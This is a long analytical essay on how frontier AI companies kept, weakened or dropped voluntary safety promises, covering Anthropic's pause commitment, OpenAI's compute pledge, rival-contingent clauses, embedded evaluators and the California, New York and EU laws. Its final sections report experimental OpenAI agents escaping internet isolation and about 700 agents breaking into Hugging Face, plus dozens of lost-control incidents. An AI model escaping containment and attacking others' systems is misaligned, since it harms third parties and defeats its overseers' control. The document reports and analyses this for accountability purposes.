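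On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said that experimental releases let it gather feedback, and that Google would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a first card on 16 April, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a fuller account of its tests for dangerous abilities. The model had improved significantly at hacking, but Google concluded it had not reached a critical level.

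In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a publicly available model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations. They also complained that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them or saying whether the British institute was among them. They wanted Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports and to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

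Google DeepMind told *Time* that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that the British institute and other outside testers, such as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5. But it also said that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March.

Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the commitments. The signers promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had. They promised public transparency but set no date for it, and they never defined "deploy." The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about the purpose of the commitments. A safety report lets outsiders question a decision to release a model, and by late April millions of people could already have used this model. Calling it "experimental" is also a poor excuse for delay, since a dangerous ability does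 the same harm under any label. If Google had finished its tests before 25 March, it could have published at least a summary that day.

The sequence with the British institute is harder to defend, because the purpose of the Bletchley understanding was testing before release, and both Google and Google DeepMind were on the list. But the chair's statement did not oblige Google to give the institute any particular model, so this too was a breach of what Sunak had announced more than of anything Google had signed. Google DeepMind did give the institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, according to the parliamentary question that Narayan declined to answer in January 2026.

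### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline with a draft. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, it published an eight-page document that METR listed as a "Risk Management Framework (Draft)." The draft applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing. It therefore didn't cover Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months.

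That made 10 May the new deadline, and xAI missed it, as The Midas Project pointed out a few days later. In July the company launched Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a safety report. It published the finished framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own.

The final version is more specific than most. Besides thresholds for help with weapons, it limits dishonesty, as measured by MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it does not believe when under pressure. xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the tests. An outsider can check this limit, which is an advantage over a threshold of "meaningful" help. But xAI chose the number itself, and a model that lies in 49% of the tests would pass.

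## Promises that single companies made and later changed

The Seoul signers could revise their safety frameworks as long as they published their reasons, and Anthropic has done so often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 and had reached its ninth version by July 2026. In those revisions, Anthropic removed the policy's central promise, to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a large share of its computing power to safety research, but reportedly never did.

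### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put them in place in time.

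The policy set out when Anthropic would pause training and when it could resume. The company would test a model during training each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. It would also test every three months to catch later improvements. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had shown that the warning was false or put the security in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

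Anthropic allowed for one exception. In an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. But it added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

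The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If even temporary measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers, or delete its weights if the problem was security. But a new footnote made an exception if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Because its own addition to the risk would then be small, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected this argument thirteen months earlier, and the policy's summary did not mention the exception.

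On its policy updates page, Anthropic admitted some lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The new version relaxed two of the rules Anthropic had failed to meet, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the margin. Its reasons were respectable, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the lapses, because no outsider could have compiled the list.

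Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to keep from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic should expect suspicion for narrowing the requirement just as it came into force.

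### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had done part of the required work by publishing a report on sabotage risks from its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

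Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its level 3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop theft by most states. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

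A conditional promise to delay survives in an appendix, for models that Anthropic classes as "highly capable." It applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

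Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which adds little because every company has that freedom. In the current text, it also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Both conditions also depend on the meaning of "highly capable." Anthropic ties the term to its threshold for automated research, which it revised in April and again in July. Under the July wording, if AI progress would have slowed by half without AI tools and the tools restored its usual pace, Anthropic would not count that as the acceleration needed to cross the threshold, however much of the research the tools did. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize."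 A separate test, whether models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, still applies.

Anthropic now offers more information in place of the old promise. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most worrying internal ones, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because rivals already create similar risks, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

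Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and that it has significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require a review of any report, though that review may be private. Anthropic has gone beyond these requirements. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

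### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that one company's restraint cannot control the total risk. It said that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead."

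Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The company also could not meet the strictest security standard alone. The research organisation RAND had described that standard as "currently not possible."

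Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, began with a similar view but became more favourable to the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it.

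The policy Anthropic announced in 2023 contained the words "commit to pause," although the announcement used the word "implicitly." Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, referred to the old commitments to pause as "implied," which understates them.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about its competitors to know which situation it is in. When that happens, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the 2024 version would have kept the strong ones.

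Williams and Freund thought that a company so worried about collective action should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's calls for binding rules since June 2026 partly answer that criticism. The rewrite is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below limits the company had set.

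Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen." This means it withdrew the promise before it was tested. The old policy had already had effects by then. Anthropic says it forced the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

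### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date."

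In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised resources, citing people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's account of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. One person said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

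If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team could have expected 20 units a year on the first reading of the promise and five on the second. Because the promise covered only power secured "to date," neither amount would have grown as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI had later tripled its supply, it could have met even the more generous reading with less than 7% of the new total.

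*The New Yorker* later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That falls short on either reading of the pledge unless OpenAI's total supply had grown severalfold in the meantime. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources or a summary of someone else's reporting. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter, though it could easily do so because it knows which team used its chips.

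Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) recalled his remark that August in a story about later departures, including those of John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and several other safety researchers. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* acknowledges that the team did useful work in its ten months. For instance, it studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

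The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still give the remaining computing power to its other safety researchers. But the people best placed to make it keep the promise have left, and OpenAI made the promise without naming anyone outside the company who could check it.

### Clauses about careless rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI said in the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it would release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

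The argument for such a clause is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival's chatbot will tell anyone how to grow a dangerous virus, a would-be attacker can use that chatbot, so OpenAI's expensive filters no longer prevent much harm, though they still inconvenience honest biologists. By keeping them, OpenAI might lose customers to the careless company and gain almost nothing in safety.

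This assumes that the two models are close substitutes, and they may not be. The rival's model could be harder to obtain or worse at correcting a novice's mistakes. The rival might also fix its model a week after OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions. It must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is the best of these, because outsiders could see it and object. The last condition is weak on its own. If a rival's filters stop 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own drop from stopping 99% to 50% and still meet it, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's change to justify weakening its own safeguards. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would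 prevent that.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | None attached |
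| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, announce it, avoid a meaningful rise in risk, stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own case or safeguards are strong enough | Applies only to "highly capable" models |

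Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it has no conditions, not even a requirement to make a public announcement. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it applies only after a rival has released something.

Such a clause makes the strength of a company's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor. Customers and governments can no longer tell from the text what the company will do, because that depends on what other companies do. But a company is more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to lose the market. This defence is stronger for a clause that sets a high bar and requires a public announcement than for Google's sentence.

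### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it began a wider pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

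Under new controls, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Eleven days without frontier training is a real setback for a company in a close race. The pause was also the kind that Anthropic promised in 2023, in which a company resumes only after improving its safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough. It also stopped after something had gone wrong in its own systems, which is much easier to justify to investors than stopping because a test suggests that the next model might be dangerous.

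### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

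OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that work on site under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The evaluator Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test's scoring).

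| Evaluator | Host | Access | Right to publish | What the company may restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Publishes its results, with no veto for Anthropic, and can disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Can require redactions of non-public information |
| SecureBio, Accenture | Anthropic | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's | Set separately from METR's terms |
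| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, within an agreed scope | Reports to the company and the public | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| METR, Goodfire | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Publish independently | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

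Anthropic has no veto over what its evaluators publish, an important point that Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but its right to redact can still keep much of their work from the public. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

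That is a serious reason, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of an assessment meant to reduce risk, but it is also commercially convenient. METR used its right to say that the redactions mattered and listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Redaction was much less of a problem in the spring, when METR examined models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

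NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord asks for much less than Altman promised, so OpenAI may have met its commitments under the accord while falling short of his promise.

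The limits on access matter. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted a scoped pilot seven weeks later. That was probably a sensible compromise, because Apollo will still see training and internal use, and it can tell the public what it was not allowed to see.

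Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, and that Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR.

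### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar principles, grades companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. Its researchers gather published documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable AI. The institute averages the panel's grades.

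A company's answers to the questionnaire can include details it has not gathered in one place. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) for the July 2025 edition, OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. The institute did not inspect the tests, so this is OpenAI's own account.

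In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got higher than a D for its plans to control much more capable AI. A company's overall grade partly hides this, because good marks for sharing information or protecting whistleblowers can raise it.

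The panel's judgements are harder to repeat than the yes-or-no scores that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signers, though experts can notice an empty promise that would score well on a checklist. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Using an outside panel reduces the risk that this campaigning biases the results, but the institute still chooses the panel and the indicators.

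The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three months after the December edition, so its safety framework grade is based on a policy it no longer follows. Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in too late for it to count toward their December grades.

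## When promises became law

By December 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had no safety framework that METR would count, and none of them faced a penalty. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now contain versions of the same commitment, to publish a framework and follow it. Companies still write their own frameworks, but failing to follow them can now break the law.

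### California's second attempt

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers hire outside auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audit requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

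The technology industry had lobbied against this bill too, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and required companies to report some types of incidents only if they caused actual harm. The narrower reporting requirement became very important ten months later.

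The act applies to "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall only on large ones, which together with their affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework and comply with it, covering its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of models it uses internally;
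- publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than the release, summarising its risk assessments and any part that outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

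Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach.

Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test any model above its biology threshold before release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. If it had made that promise only at Seoul, critics could complain, but under SB 53 the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. If the company also falsely claims that it ran the test, that is a separate violation. A $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, which takes in that much about every ten minutes. Such a company probably has more to fear from the lawsuit itself and the documents disclosed in it.

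The company still chooses nearly everything that goes into the framework. It must describe how it sets thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. It must explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to hire any. It can rewrite the whole document if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The act also doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. The most important promise made at Seoul, to hold back a model whose risks a company can't control, has legal force in California only if the company repeats it in its framework.

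This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. Separating the two is defensible, because a company that risks a lawsuit over every ambitious sentence will write fewer of them. But it means that when Anthropic dropped its pause promise two months later, it probably didn't change the document that California could enforce.

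The Midas Project has argued at least twice that OpenAI broke the act. In February 2026 it complained that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. In a framework with legal force, ambiguous wording can be a defence as well as an embarrassment. In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. By early December the attorney general had announced no penalty over either complaint.

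### New York's copy, with a regulator

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban. They also replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, including the definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act applies from 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with over $500 million in revenue, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes.

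New York's law kept two useful differences from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. The state's Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If developers publish frameworks too vague to be useful, the department may be able to demand more detail, while California's legislature would need to act again. That could make New York's law stronger despite the borrowed text, though nobody yet knows how the department will use its power.

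Accounts of the maximum fine differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but Hochul's office, announcing the deal in December 2025, gave $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, regardless of where the company is based or what it has promised. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk." The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

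These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times what California could demand for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

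Safety frameworks come in through the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. No company has to sign it, but the act's duties apply either way. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets those duties, until official technical standards replace it. One that doesn't sign must show the Commission by its own means. The Code is therefore voluntary in a different sense from the Seoul commitments, because companies can choose only how to comply. The Maloney Act similarly left American brokers free to stay outside but made doing so less convenient.

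Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signers write a framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They also send the office a report on each model by the time they release it, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria set in advance. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to the Seoul promise to hold models back. The company still defines "acceptable," but a regulator with access to the unredacted documents can challenge its definition. The public sees much less, because signers have to publish only summaries, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

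By August 2025 the Code's signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral signed even though it had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation. It therefore has to show another way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. That complaint is partly fair, because the act never mentions a safety framework, but a regulator has to ask for something more specific than "assess and mitigate" if it wants to compare companies.

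| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Under the Code, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | Under the Code, to the AI Office by the time of release |
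| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations by the governor's account | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
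| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

### Frontier models below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the plain wording of SB 53, models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations do not count as frontier models.

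Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with 3 × 10²⁵ more of reinforcement learning. California counts both stages, so the total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is 10% short. What follows depends on the developer's other models:

- If it has never begun to train anything above 10²⁶, it isn't a frontier developer. It needs no framework, however dangerous the model is.
- If it has trained another model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it is a frontier developer and must have a framework, but the framework has to cover only the larger model. It can release the smaller one without a risk report, and need not tell the state about an incident that involves only that one.
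- If it adds another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to the smaller model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and all the duties apply to it.

In Europe, the Commission would presume systemic risk in all three cases.

Anthropic is probably in the position of the developer with one larger model, since "most" implies that at least one exceeded the threshold. It publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but those reports are voluntary again, and Anthropic could stop publishing them without breaking California's SB 53. Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because it doesn't require companies to publish how much computing power they used. Kaplan added that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

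California's legislators foresaw part of this. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, they accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may need further legislation. They do not seem to have expected models at the frontier to escape the law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* had warned that a fixed threshold would exclude equally powerful models trained with less computing power while still covering old, inefficient ones. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

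Lowering the figure to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposed in June for a federal law, would help only for a while, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ today will need 10²⁵ in three years. A threshold based on tested ability, like the one Hassabis suggested, would not go out of date in this way, though it would be harder to apply.

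### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's law faced its first serious test in July 2026, but it did not apply. During OpenAI's cybersecurity test, experimental models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

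California found that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the act's definitions. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk," which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the state's view, the attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers, met none of these tests. Mission Local also reports that the act didn't cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

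New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped if its regulator read the borrowed definition the same way. The European Code comes closer to helping, since it gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so a company could argue that they don't cover an unreleased research model.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law before its models attacked anyone.

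Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers at the same time (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it controls. The suit relies on two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice, but neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions the act among the grounds.

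Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had disclosed 27. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

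OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other companies have the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI told the public about only a third of its incidents. No court had ruled on any of this by early December.

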